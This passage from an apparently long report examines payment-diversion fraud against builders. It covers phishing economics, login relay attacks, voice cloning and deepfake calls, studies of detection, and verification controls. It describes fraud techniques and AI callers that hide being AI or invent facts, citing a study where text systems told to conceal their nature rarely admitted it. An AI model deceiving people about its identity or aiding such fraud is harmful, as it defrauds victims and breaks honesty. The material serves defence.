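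The cash-out limit discourages this. At $2 per target, the group from the earlier example spends $10,000 to reach its yearly limit with five $900,000 payments. With $20,000 payments, it would need 225 victims and 225,000 targets, at a cost of $450,000. Its profit before fixed costs would fall from $1.61 million to $1.17 million, so it would do better to stay with large payments while it could find them.

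Launderers may also want a minimum fee. If they charged $5,000 per payment instead of a 40% share, and charged it even if the bank froze the money, V* would be about $11,700 at $2 per target. It couldn't fall below about $8,300 even if research and correspondence cost nothing.

A group that can recruit only students with personal bank accounts may have no use for a $900,000 payment, because it would stand out immediately in such an account. A $20,000 payment meant for a subcontractor is close to ideal for that group. Easier tailoring of phishing messages therefore probably helps smaller groups most.

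### Sender authentication and login security

Three standards let a mail server check where a message came from. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner specify what the receiving server should do if neither check matches the visible sender. A contractor that sets up all three makes its exact address hard to forge.

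An email can meet the authentication standards even if a criminal sent it. The June campaign's emails passed SPF and DKIM because the criminals sent them from a properly configured Slovak domain. A criminal who registers a domain that resembles a contractor's, as Oludayo Adeagbo did, can configure it properly too. Liu and colleagues found that only 10% of the emails in one public phishing collection had a forged sender address. The share may be low partly because authentication gives criminals a reason to stop forging addresses, and a company without authentication would probably see more forgeries.

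Mail from a hacked mailbox, such as an architect's, passes all of these checks because the owner's own server sends and signs it. The only technical remedy is to keep criminals out of the account.

A password with a one-time code is no longer enough to keep intruders out of an email account. In a relay attack, the victim types both into a fake login page, which passes them to the real one within seconds and captures the logged-in session. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, describes an August 2026 campaign that used this method against Microsoft 365 users in North America and Europe. Once inside, the intruders looked for staff who handled payments and collected their emails, which is how an invoice fraud would begin.

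Phishing-resistant login defeats the relay. The user signs in with a passkey or a hardware key that works only with the website where the user registered it, so even an employee who believes a false page is real can't hand over the login. Phishing-resistant login is therefore a better investment against tailored emails than anything that depends on spotting them.

Secure login still leaves gaps. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used device code phishing, in which the victim signs in on a genuine page but unknowingly authorises the attacker's device. A passkey may not prevent that, because the page is real. Companies can block this type of login if they don't need it. Because the compromised mailbox may be the architect's, as in Cedar Rapids, a project owner would also have to require secure login from its designers and contractors.

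### Filters that read the message

When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one out of 3,949. (They had told the filter to let the emails through for the experiment itself.) Microsoft is more optimistic. According to SecurityBrief Asia, it says AI-written attacks still leave the usual signals, such as suspicious domains and odd sending patterns. Both can be right, because a million similar emails in three days form an obvious pattern, while one email to one clerk from a new domain gives a filter few signals to detect.

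Some researchers have trained filters on the language of the emails. Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, report almost perfect scores on a set of 7,990 emails. But AI wrote the fraudulent emails, while the legitimate ones came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002. Even a very simple model based on word frequencies scored almost perfectly. It may have learned to tell modern AI prose from office email of 25 years ago, which would be useless in a company whose own staff write with AI. One of the filters missed only one fraudulent email, whose body was just "Sent from my phone." Real BEC often begins with messages nearly that short.

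Checking the sender's claimed identity is more promising. The filter that Liu and colleagues built works out which organisation an email appears to come from and looks up that organisation's real domains. It flags the email if it was sent from any other domain and asks the reader to do something. It caught 86.4% of 14,672 AI-written phishing emails. Better prose doesn't help a criminal get past this check, because the email still comes from a domain that isn't the organisation's. The filter could well have caught Adeagbo's emails, provided it had the real domain of Rodgers Builders.

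For a project business it has three weaknesses. It can't catch mail from a hacked account, and it ignores messages in which the sender claims no identity, such as "Hi, are you available?" It also wrongly flags 0.81% of legitimate email. If one email in a thousand is fraudulent, that means about nine false alarms for every fraudulent email it catches, and a clerk who sees that many may well ignore the next alert. Joint ventures would probably produce a disproportionate number of false alarms because they have new names and mixed domains.

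Filters also discourage criminals less than one might expect from their catch rates. If each email costs three cents and each reply costs $20, V* is about $5,300. Blocking nine in ten emails everywhere raises V* only to about $6,000, because the group loses just three cents on each blocked email. Call-backs that stop nine in ten frauds raise it far more, because by then the group has paid for the whole conversation. The filter is still worth having, because each company that uses it receives only a tenth as many false requests. But a group that can send ten times as many emails at a few cents each will try to make up the difference.

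### Staff training

The research on phishing training is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found it effective and three that found little benefit. At their university, 5.3% and 7.0% of staff clicked on the emails in two training campaigns in 2024, and 4.1% clicked on a similar generic email in the later experiment. Training may have helped, but the researchers note that more people may have been on holiday or had inactive accounts during the experiment.

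All the staff had received a warning and training materials a week before the personalised emails began to arrive, and about one in ten still clicked. A company that gives no such warning would probably have a higher click rate.

Even good training can't keep intruders out of a company's mailboxes by itself. If 20 people receive an email and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one will click is 88%. If training halves each person's risk, the chance is still 64%. Phishing-resistant login protects people even if they click, so the company doesn't need all 20 to be careful.

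Training could do more to encourage reporting. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people who didn't intend to click were less likely to report an email, and more likely to delete it, the more personalized it was. Deleting the email protects the recipient, but the company can't warn other staff unless someone reports it. Staff may assume that a message about their own project went only to them, so training should tell them that colleagues may have received similar ones.

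The usual advice to look for spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing has become less useful, and it can do harm if clerks take good writing as a sign that a request is genuine. Clerks don't need to judge the writing if they make the same phone call to check every request to change bank details. A company can test whether they do by sending its finance staff a simulated request from a supplier and counting how many make the call.

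## What cloned voices and synthetic video change

A clerk who doubts an email from the chief executive may feel reassured if the chief executive then calls. A voice clone lets a criminal make that call in a voice the clerk knows. Cloning now costs very little, so its value to a criminal depends on how often it deceives people and how long it stays convincing during a conversation.

### Making a clone

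One neural network turns a sample of someone's speech into a compact description of the voice, and a second uses that description to produce new speech. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that the second network can start from typed text or a recording of someone else talking.

Voice cloning now needs much shorter samples. In an early demonstration, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency cloned its president's voice from about ten minutes of public video, according to Notebookcheck. *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish speech system, recommends 20 to 30 seconds. The system's likeness score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.56 with five seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute, its speech became badly garbled. Using the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording gave better results than using the first 20.

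Many senior managers have 20 seconds of clean speech online. *ClearMask* (2025) points out that criminals can also take samples from online meetings and phone calls. Anyone who joins a project's weekly progress meeting could record the project manager, and someone who hacks a mailbox might find old meeting recordings through it. A supplier's billing clerk has probably never given a public talk, but a criminal can phone the clerk with a routine question and record the answer.

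Poor recordings are less of an obstacle to voice cloning than they were. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model from Zyphra that can run live on a laptop or smartphone. Clones made from samples recorded in everyday conditions scored 77.3 out of 100 for likeness, compared with 79.3 for two genuine recordings of the same person. The score fell to 58.1 when the model worked from the raw sample instead of a compact description of the voice. These scores came from software that the developers had also used to train the model, so human listeners might find the clones less convincing.

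### Holding a conversation

A voicemail is one-way, so a criminal can type the message and regenerate the audio until it sounds right. On a live call, the criminal can either speak while software converts their voice or have a language model generate replies for the cloned voice to speak.

Voice conversion now adds little delay. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports a built-in delay of 20 milliseconds, too short to notice on a phone call, though this excludes computing time. Zheng, Zhao and Wang (2026) say in *X-VC* that it is still hard to combine a close likeness with a short delay. Conversion also changes only the sound of the voice, and the criminal still chooses the words, so a clerk may notice if a blunt site director suddenly becomes chatty.

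An automated caller traditionally has to transcribe what the other person says, compose a reply and turn it into speech. The last step is now fast. *Alania-2* starts speaking within about a tenth of a second. It is harder to judge when the other person has finished, and a system that misjudges this either interrupts or leaves an odd silence. Some newer models process sound directly, which removes some of these steps.

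Cloning a voice does not copy the speaker's memories. A criminal or a language model using the clone probably could not name the subcontractor who walked off the site on Tuesday, unless that was in a mailbox they had read. Language models also tend to invent answers. In one experiment, a participant asked an automated caller to name the chief executive it claimed to know. The caller made up a name and a history of meetings, and the participant hung up.

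Asking the caller whether it is an AI is a poor test. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that text systems told to hide that they were AI admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Voice systems behaved somewhat differently, but a human criminal using voice conversion could truthfully say no.

### Live video

Face-swapping software tracks the position of the impostor's head, eyes and mouth, then draws the target's face in the same pose and blends it into the picture. The meeting program receives the result as if it came from an ordinary webcam. At 30 frames a second, the software has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame, so it has to leave out some detail. It also needs pictures of the target, which company websites and conference talks often supply.

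A hand in front of the face, a turned head or a sudden change of light can disrupt a synthetic face, especially if the software worked only from front-facing images of the target. Newer software handles these better, so a smooth picture is little proof that the face is real. If converting the voice takes longer than generating the face, the lips move ahead of the sound unless the software delays the picture.

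A live fake video call can go wrong in more ways than a fake phone call, but the criminal can blame a bad connection for a blurred face, or turn the camera off after a minute and continue by voice. A prerecorded video, like the one in the Arup fraud, avoids most of the technical problems but can't answer questions.

### How well people recognise clones

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that recognising a voice and judging whether it is real are separate tasks. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both tasks using clones of 220 people's voices. They played 304 listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, compared with typically about 11% for two different people with similar voices.

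This result is especially relevant to payment fraud because the listeners didn't know that some of the voices were clones. A clerk who answers the phone is also usually wondering who is calling, not whether the voice is synthetic. But the listeners had never met the speakers and were comparing two short clips, whereas a clerk may have heard the finance director every week for years.

A second group of 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with clones made from about four minutes of speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) used an online game with fake speech from 138 systems.

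| Test | Listeners | Fakes correctly identified | Real voices correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other synthetic voices added | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

The 71% includes older systems that are easier to spot. The figure for commercial systems was 61%, the same as in the test by Barrington and colleagues. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned speech, which may have taken away useful clues. In all these tests, people knew some voices were fake, so a clerk who isn't expecting a fake would probably do worse.

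Listeners in Müller and Choong's study recognised real speech less often than those in a similar 2021 study, who recognised it 73% of the time. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. That is plausible, but some of the real clips in the new study, which came from three different collections, may have sounded odder.

Tests with a scam script are rarer. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of 16 scam calls to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time, though they often felt fairly confident. Many took pauses and filler words as signs of a human, but the researchers had written these into the synthetic speech too. The score is only a rough guide because the clips used just two human and two synthetic voices, so misjudging one voice could lead to several wrong answers.

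Knowing the speaker should make a cloned voice easier to detect, but there is little evidence on how much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies. Five found accuracy between 60% and 80%, and most of the others found lower accuracy. In one, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake in 37% of cases. They could also answer that they had no idea, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

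*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* gives a more encouraging result. People who knew a speaker rated the clone as less trustworthy than the real voice, or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clone higher. A clone may therefore sound slightly wrong to someone who knows the speaker well, but a clerk who notices this could still blame a cold or a bad line.

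Barrington and colleagues cite some studies in which people were only slightly better than chance at telling real video from fake, and one on political speeches in which they were right at least 80% of the time. Viewers know how famous politicians speak and what they are likely to say, but a finance employee in a distant office may know far less about the group's finance chief.

### Experiments with automated calls

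In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is phishing by telephone), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that phoned people and talked to them without a human operator. They paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them fictitious company information. Each volunteer took three calls, one of which was an attempt to obtain a secret.

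The system succeeded with 124 of the volunteers, or 52%. It obtained the chief executive's direct number from 61% of those it asked, the secretary's social security number from 50% and the secretary's password from 44%. Warnings reduced disclosure considerably. Of the volunteers told only to act professionally, 77% disclosed the secret, compared with 33% of those told that the company had suffered telephone attacks and had a duty to protect its information.

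An attack call cost about $0.39, and a successful disclosure cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the warning. Speech synthesis made up 72% of the cost of a call, so a group that ran a free speech model on its own computer might have paid about $0.11 per call.

The system often paused for around two seconds, and it interrupted people who were spelling out a password. When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of the volunteers said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of that may be hindsight, but evidently many people gave secrets to a voice they thought was artificial. The experiment used stock voices, so it didn't test what cloning a familiar person's voice would add.

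*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested cloned-voice calls on seven pairs of relatives or friends. Researchers cloned one person's voice and called the other from what looked like that person's number. The calls were highly persuasive, but seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, and people may react differently to a relative in trouble than to a colleague asking for a bank transfer.

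*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which asked 4,100 American adults to judge a recording or transcript of a call. Of these, 16.5% said they would or might do what the caller asked, rising to 36% when a cloned voice played a sister in distress. Participants were responding to an imagined situation, and none of them spoke to a caller or disclosed anything.

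The best synthetic voices did about as well as human ones. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded, which fits the earlier finding that people gave secrets to an obvious machine. The caller with a sister's cloned voice did better than a fake bank employee, but also had a more moving story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the clone from that of the story.

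The team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, estimates that human callers paid US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the profitable AI models would earn $1 to $3 an hour. These models would need 226 to 655 days of non-stop calling to recover the development cost of about $16,000. Many scam call centres operate in countries with lower wages, so human callers often cost less than the comparison assumes.

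These estimates are for scams on consumers. A group that diverts a $900,000 progress payment keeps $324,000 after the base-case deductions for banks and launderers, enough to pay people for thousands of hours of calls.

### How far the volunteers resemble accounts staff

The 52% is probably far higher than the share of accounts staff who would divert a payment after one call. The volunteers had nothing to lose, and their instructions made helping callers part of the job. They could also give away a password in one sentence, whereas a clerk diverting a payment has to change a supplier record or set up a transfer, and a colleague may have to approve it.

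Real clerks face pressures that the volunteers didn't, such as a real boss and a deadline. The effect of the warnings may carry over to real workplaces better than the success rate, since all the volunteers had the same artificial job and differed mainly in what they had heard about the danger.

Tests on people who don't know they are being tested avoid some of these problems. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues called 3,000 people at a university without warning them. A false caller ID led significantly more of them to reveal their social security number. A criminal can combine this old trick with a cloned voice, so that the clerk sees the name they expect on the screen and hears the voice that goes with it.

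Keepnet quotes a median failure rate of about 2% for simulated phone attacks on companies' own staff, from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Keepnet sells such simulations and supplied data for the report, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The 2% and the 52% come from different tasks, and neither measures how often a clerk would send money. Still, a company that plans for half its staff to fail is probably overestimating the number.

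### Software that listens for fakes

Software detects synthetic speech better than people do in laboratory tests. The detector in Müller and Choong's study was right 94.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer kinds of synthetic speech, one of which is now the most common among free models. Its developers trained it partly on public data, and the test clips also came from public collections, so it may be less accurate on a criminal's new clone. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells detection software.

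Accuracy figures for real fraud calls are scarce. A phone line removes high frequencies and compresses the rest, which can hide the traces a detector relies on, and a building site adds noise. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* calls reliable detection "largely unresolved" because new cloning methods keep appearing. Barrington and colleagues say that most detection methods analyse a file after the call and don't work during it.

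Video detectors have similar weaknesses. They learn the traces left by particular deepfake programs, and video-call compression removes fine detail from both real and fake faces. A criminal can also buy the detector and test a deepfake on it before calling.

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls, one of them fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. It will flag about 100 real calls and, on average, 0.95 fake ones, so only about one alarm in 106 will be correct.

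The table shows how this changes when the software performs worse or when the company checks only risky calls. For risky calls, it assumes that 1% of requests are false, as in the earlier example of a contractor's log. The last row uses the accuracy that Barrington and colleagues measured in human listeners.

| Calls checked | Share that are fake | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Alarms that are real fakes |
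|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| All calls, on poor lines | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 527 |
| Requests to change bank details | 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | About 1 in 2 |
| The same requests, judged by ear | 1 in 100 | 61% | 33% | 1 in 54 |

A detector is therefore much more useful on the few calls that could lead to a payment than on every incoming call. Asking staff to listen for fakes is a bad substitute, because they would doubt a third of genuine callers and miss two in five fakes.

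Staff shouldn't rely on the detector alone, even for risky calls, because it misses one fake in 20, and perhaps one in six with newer speech models. A clerk who hears no alarm may take that as proof that the caller is genuine and skip a better check.

### What a clone does to the smallest payment worth attacking

A cloned voice mainly raises p, the chance that a target pays, in the formula for V*, the smallest payment worth attacking. It does so by defeating one check, the recognition of a familiar voice. Suppose a clerk who knows the chief executive would believe a stranger's imitation one time in four but a clone three times in four. If nothing else changes, p triples and V* falls by two-thirds.

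| Cost per target | V* without a clone | V* if p triples |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $556,000 | $185,000 |
| $2 | $5,600 | $1,850 |

Cloning a voice adds little to the group's costs, because the group needs to call only the few people who reply to its first message. The tripling is an assumption, however, since no experiment described here compares how people who control payments respond to a cloned voice and to a stranger's voice telling the same story.

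The average effect would also be smaller, because many companies don't rely on recognising voices. If p triples at 40% of companies and is unchanged at the rest, the average rises by a factor of 1.8, and V* in the base case falls to about $309,000. A clone does little against a company that makes a call-back, since the criminal would also have to answer the real person's phone.

Voice cloning helps most in executive impersonation, because staff often know how their own managers sound. In invoice fraud, the clerk may never have spoken to the supplier, especially at the start of a project, so any confident voice can work. Clones become more useful later, when the clerk knows the contractor's billing manager from a year of monthly calls and no longer thinks of checking.

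### Whether any of this is new

In the Tecnimont fraud of 2018, human impostors succeeded without cloned voices. In a telephone campaign in the first half of 2025, attackers persuaded employees at dozens of organisations to give them access to their employers' systems. The security company Mandiant, quoted by the N.C. Department of Information Technology (2026), stresses that a live person steers the conversation in such attacks. In *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026), JPMorganChase says that the criminals' objective has not changed.

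The experiments give this view some support. Synthetic callers were about as persuasive as human ones, and Heiding and colleagues see cheap automation as the main danger at present. An imperfect voice may be enough if the employee believes the story and has the power to pay.

But an actor usually can't sound like a particular person to someone who knows that person well. This hardly matters when the fraudster poses as a lawyer the employee has never met, as in the New York indictment. The clearest thing cloning adds is the ability to impersonate someone whose voice the employee knows, such as a chief executive.

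Voice cloning also reduces the number of people needed to carry out a fraud. One criminal can speak as the finance director and then as the project manager, and an automated system can hold many conversations at once. With voice conversion, somebody still has to talk convincingly, but that person no longer needs the right accent, age or sex. An automated caller removes the need for a convincing human speaker, but it is more likely to go wrong when the clerk asks something unexpected.

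For large companies the change may be modest, because criminals trying to divert a payment of several million dollars could already afford to hire good actors. The change is probably greater for a small family builder, where the owner rings the office from the site and tells the bookkeeper to pay someone. Before voice cloning, a stranger would have had little hope of imitating the owner, and a $20,000 payment wouldn't have justified much effort. Recognising the owner's voice was therefore a reasonable check, and it may have been the firm's only one.

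## Checking bank details and approving payments

A bookkeeper who hangs up and calls the owner's own number doesn't have to judge whether the caller's voice is real. In principle, a control should still work as imitation improves if it depends on something the caller can't supply, such as a number already on file or a second employee's right to release payments.

Past frauds can roughly test this idea. If it is right, checks based on documents, voices or inside knowledge should fail even when staff carry them out properly, while call-backs should fail mainly when staff leave them unfinished or use a number the criminal supplied.

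### Changing a supplier's bank details

A request to change a supplier's bank details should go through six steps:

1. Record the request.
2. Stop payments to that supplier.
3. Call the supplier on a number held since the signing of the contract.
4. Have a second person approve the change.
5. Tell the supplier's existing contacts about it.
6. Hold the first payment to the new account.

The record shows when the request arrived, how it came, who sent it and what has happened to that supplier's payments before. In Baltimore, a bank returned a payment meant for a city supplier because it considered the transfer fraudulent. CBS News reports that the hacker then asked the city on 5 January 2021 to switch to an account at a third bank, and the city sent $376,213 two days later. A record linking the returned payment to the new request would have given staff a strong reason not to send the money.

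Finance can also ask colleagues whether they have heard about a change of bank details. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Invoice and mandate fraud* (2022), written for Britain's National Health Service, suggests asking the procurement team whether the supplier has told them too. On a building project, the person to ask is the project manager, who may speak to the contractor every day.

Some organisations rely on paperwork, which is useful as a record but doesn't verify a change of bank details by itself. For riskier changes, the authority's 2026 guidance on payment diversion recommends a form signed by the supplier's finance director or company secretary. It also suggests asking for the dates and amounts of the last three transactions. But a criminal who can read the supplier's mailbox can look up the transactions and copy the signature. In a later fraud on Baltimore, the impostor submitted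 all the documents needed to change an account, and an official told The Baltimore Banner that the employees had broken no city policy.

Stopping payments keeps money from leaving before new bank details are confirmed. A company quoted by the US Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) said a fraudster's new bank details went into its system before the treasury department could confirm them.

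The company could instead keep paying the old account until it has checked the request. If the contractor has closed that account, the bank will normally return the money. This fails if a criminal has already changed the record once, because the "old" account is then the criminal's. Stopping payments, however, lets anyone delay a contractor's money by sending false requests. The company should therefore resume payments as soon as the contractor confirms by phone that it hasn't changed banks.

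The call-back is the most important check. The National Crime Agency also tells builders to call the supplier on a previously used number before they transfer money. The clerk should ask the supplier to read out the new account number, because a busy person may just say yes if the clerk reads it out.

A case from Western Australia shows how a call-back can go wrong. Mobius, an electrical contractor, had invoiced Inoteq for A$235,400 for work on a Rio Tinto project, according to HRD's *Cyberattack fallout*. On 28 April 2022, someone who had broken into Mobius's email account told Inoteq that the bank details had changed. An Inoteq employee telephoned Mobius to check. Mobius's director said they had not changed, but the line was bad and the caller couldn't understand him. Inoteq then asked for confirmation by email. The hacker replied with a letter on Mobius letterhead, and Inoteq paid on 29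 April. The judge, quoted in Blackmore's *Liability for bank payment fraud*, found it astonishing that nobody had called again.

Hall & Wilcox's *Cyber scammed* adds that the director thought the call was a routine check before a large payment. He could have exposed the fraud, but he didn't know that anyone had asked to change the bank details. The clerk should therefore say plainly that the company has received such a request. A supplier that didn't send it will then also learn that someone may have access to its mailbox, and can warn its other customers.

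If a call fails, the clerk should call again and never use email instead. Some crime insurance policies require a separate confirmatory call or email before a change of bank details (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026, *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*). Inoteq's email might have met such a condition, but the hacker answered it.

AFP describes another company whose staff did call, but on the number in the fraudulent email. The company escaped a loss only by luck. Its system failed to save the new details properly, and the criminal's account couldn't accept a wire transfer the company later sent.

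NHS National Services Scotland advises asking the caller for the current account details as well as the new ones. This will stop a careless criminal, but a prepared one can find the current details, which many suppliers print on every invoice. HSCNI (2022), part of Northern Ireland's health service, describes a fraud in which someone posing as a council representative obtained a contractor's account details. Another person then posed as the contractor and gave the council new ones.

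A supplier portal lets contractors log in and update their own bank details, so staff no longer have to judge whether emailed changes are genuine. The login then becomes the weak point, as in the Portland theft, so a company with a portal still needs call-backs.

A test payment alone is weak evidence that a new account belongs to the supplier. If the payer sends a dollar and asks by email whether it has arrived, a criminal who controls the account can truthfully say yes. The test works if the payer phones the supplier on a number already in the payer's records, but that call could confirm the new bank details without a test payment.

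After the call, a second person approves the change. NHS National Services Scotland tells line managers to check the steps that staff took to verify the request. The approver should check which number the clerk called, where the number came from and who answered. If the request is fraudulent, an approver who reads only the email and the form sees only what the criminal wanted the company to see. Brady Martz's *Payment Fraud on Construction Projects* also recommends limiting who can update supplier records.

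Finance should send the notice to the supplier's existing contacts at the old email address, even if the request gave a new one. But an intruder in the supplier's mailbox may have set up rules that delete it, so finance should also tell somebody at the supplier by text message or at the next progress meeting.

Holding the first payment for a few days gives the supplier time to object. If the contract doesn't allow a delay, the clerk can call the supplier on the day of payment and ask whether the money has arrived. That may expose a fraud early, but only after the money has been sent.

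### What the checks cost

If a contractor handles 60 changes of bank details a year and each takes 20 minutes to check, the checks take 20 hours a year and cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. The mean loss per business email compromise (BEC) complaint in 2025 was about $123,000, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every 123 years.

Delaying payments costs more than the clerk's time. If each change holds up a $100,000 payment for five days, interest at 5% a year comes to about $4,100 over the 60 changes. A second approver who spends ten minutes on each adds $500. Including the clerk's time, the total is about $5,600 a year, which is worth paying if the checks prevent one average loss every 22 years.

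If 1% of requests are false, as in the earlier example of a contractor's log, this company would receive a false request about every 20 months. If one in ten of those would succeed without the checks, the company would have a payment diverted about every 17 years if it didn't make them. The checks would then be worth their cost, but not by a wide margin. The margin is much wider for a company whose typical payment is $900,000, even after allowing for more interest.

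### New payees, joint ventures and lenders

A call-back requires a phone number already on file, which the payer may not have for a new subcontractor. The best time to get one is at contract signing. The two firms can then exchange bank details in person, name two people on each side who can confirm a change, and agree in the contract that neither firm will act on a change without a call. Otherwise, the payer can look up the subcontractor's main number in a licensing register or an old tender and ask for the finance department. The payer can also get the number from the subcontractor's website, provided they find the site independently, because a link in an email may lead to a fake copy.

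The phone number on file for a supplier sometimes belongs to a criminal. Someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can announce a new number, wait until the payer saves it, and only then ask to change the bank account. A clerk who calls the saved number to check the request will reach the criminal, who may have cloned the billing manager's voice. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's 2026 guidance warns that a change of contact details can come before a fraud.

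A company can prevent this by treating a new phone number as strictly as a new bank account. The supplier record should show when each number arrived and where it came from. The clerk can then call the number in the signed contract or go through the supplier's switchboard.

The payer may also have no phone number already on file for a new joint venture, but it can call the finance department of each parent company. The second call adds protection only if each parent checks the bank details against its own signed copy of the joint venture agreement. If both parents rely on the venture's shared mailbox, someone who has broken into it can get both to confirm false details.

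A contractor may borrow against its unpaid invoices or sell them, and the lender then tells the client to pay the lender directly. This looks much like fraud, since a stranger is asking for the contractor's money. A bank's payee name check can confirm the lender's name, but not that the lender is entitled to the money.

Ignoring a genuine notice is also risky. Under section 9-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, a client that pays the contractor after receiving a valid notice generally still owes the lender. But the client can ask the lender for reasonable proof of the arrangement, and may pay the contractor if the lender doesn't provide it.

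The client should call the contractor, on the number already on file, to confirm that the contractor has assigned the payments and to whom. The client should also call the lender, on a number it finds independently, to confirm the account. Calling only the contractor is not enough, because a criminal could read about a real loan in the contractor's mailbox and send a notice in the lender's name with a different account.

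### Urgent and secret payments

Executive impersonation can bypass the supplier record, so companies need other controls against it. One is dual authorisation, where the payment system won't release a payment or save a change to a supplier record until two people have approved it.

A written rule that two people must authorise a payment is much weaker than one the bank enforces. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported on nine public companies that had lost about $100 million in total to email fraud. At one of them, an accounting employee ignored the two-person rule for wire transfers and told unqualified subordinates to start the payments, according to Covington's *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018). If the bank enforces the rule, an employee acting alone can't release the money, however convincing the caller is.

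The bank's enforcement also has gaps. An approver may lend a colleague their login before a holiday, or an administrator may be able to create a second user and approve payments under both names. The company should not let the same person create users and approve payments.

Payment limits should have no exceptions for senior executives, because an impostor posing as an executive could use them too. Raising a limit should take at least a day and require approval, in the bank's system, from someone who took no part in the conversation that led to the request.

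Limits also have to cover the combined total of several payments. Business Insurance's *Nine companies lost $1 million or more apiece to cyber fraud* reports that another of the nine companies lost more than $45 million through 14 wire payments to someone posing as an executive. With a combined limit of $250,000 a day for all recently added payees, the same theft would have taken 180 banking days. This limit would also block some genuine payments, so a contractor would have to arrange large first payments in advance.

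A call, video meeting or forwarded approval should never be enough to authorise a payment. A manager can ask for a payment in a meeting, but staff should act only on an approval in the payment system. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trustmi Identifies Two Emerging Payment Fraud Threats in First Half of 2026* (2026) describes new techniques that rely on fabricated approvals and false documents. Real executives have to follow the same rule, because a finance director who sometimes phones through an urgent payment teaches staff that such calls are normal.

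Even a family building firm can use dual authorisation by having the bookkeeper prepare each payment and the owner release it in the bank's app. A criminal who cloned the owner's voice might persuade the bookkeeper to prepare a payment, but the real owner would see it waiting for approval and could reject it.

A challenge question stopped an attempted fraud at Ferrari in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that an executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition from an unfamiliar number. The messages seemed to be from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In a phone call that followed, the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and said the deal required a currency hedge. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few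 days earlier. The caller hung up. Lepido's sources were unnamed, and Ferrari declined to comment.

The question worked because the answer was recent and probably not public. But the executive was already suspicious, and a more trusting employee might not have asked. A criminal who had read Vigna's messages might have known the title, and the real Vigna might have forgotten it. A wrong answer is a good reason to stop, but calling Vigna on his usual number would have been a stronger test, because a right answer is not enough reason to pay.

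A passcode agreed in advance works in a similar way, and staff don't have to think of a good question under pressure. AFP found that 42% of organisations use passcodes for wire transfers. Each code should work only once, and nobody should send it by email.

These rules mean that employees will sometimes delay a real order. The company should promise in writing that nobody will be punished for completing a check, even if the delay costs money, and the chief executive should tell staff this in person. Dual authorisation also makes refusing easier, because an employee can say that the bank requires another approval without suggesting that the boss might be a fake.

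In the AFP survey, 35% of organisations said they dismiss staff who repeatedly fail phishing tests or open phishing emails. Such harsh penalties could do harm, because an employee who fears dismissal may hesitate to report a mistaken payment while the bank can still stop it.

### When two checks are really one

CFO Dive describes a case in which the chief financial officer of a financial services company joined a Microsoft Teams call with what seemed to be the chief executive and an outside lawyer. Both appeared to confirm a supposed acquisition, but their voices were clones controlled by the same criminals. The chief financial officer authorised the transfer. Resilience, the cyber risk firm that reported the case, recovered the money and says that calling the chief executive on a known number could have prevented the fraud.

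Baltimore had the same problem in 2021. It received a letter, a voided cheque and a call from someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer. One impostor could have supplied all three, and because the call was incoming, it did not confirm the caller's identity.

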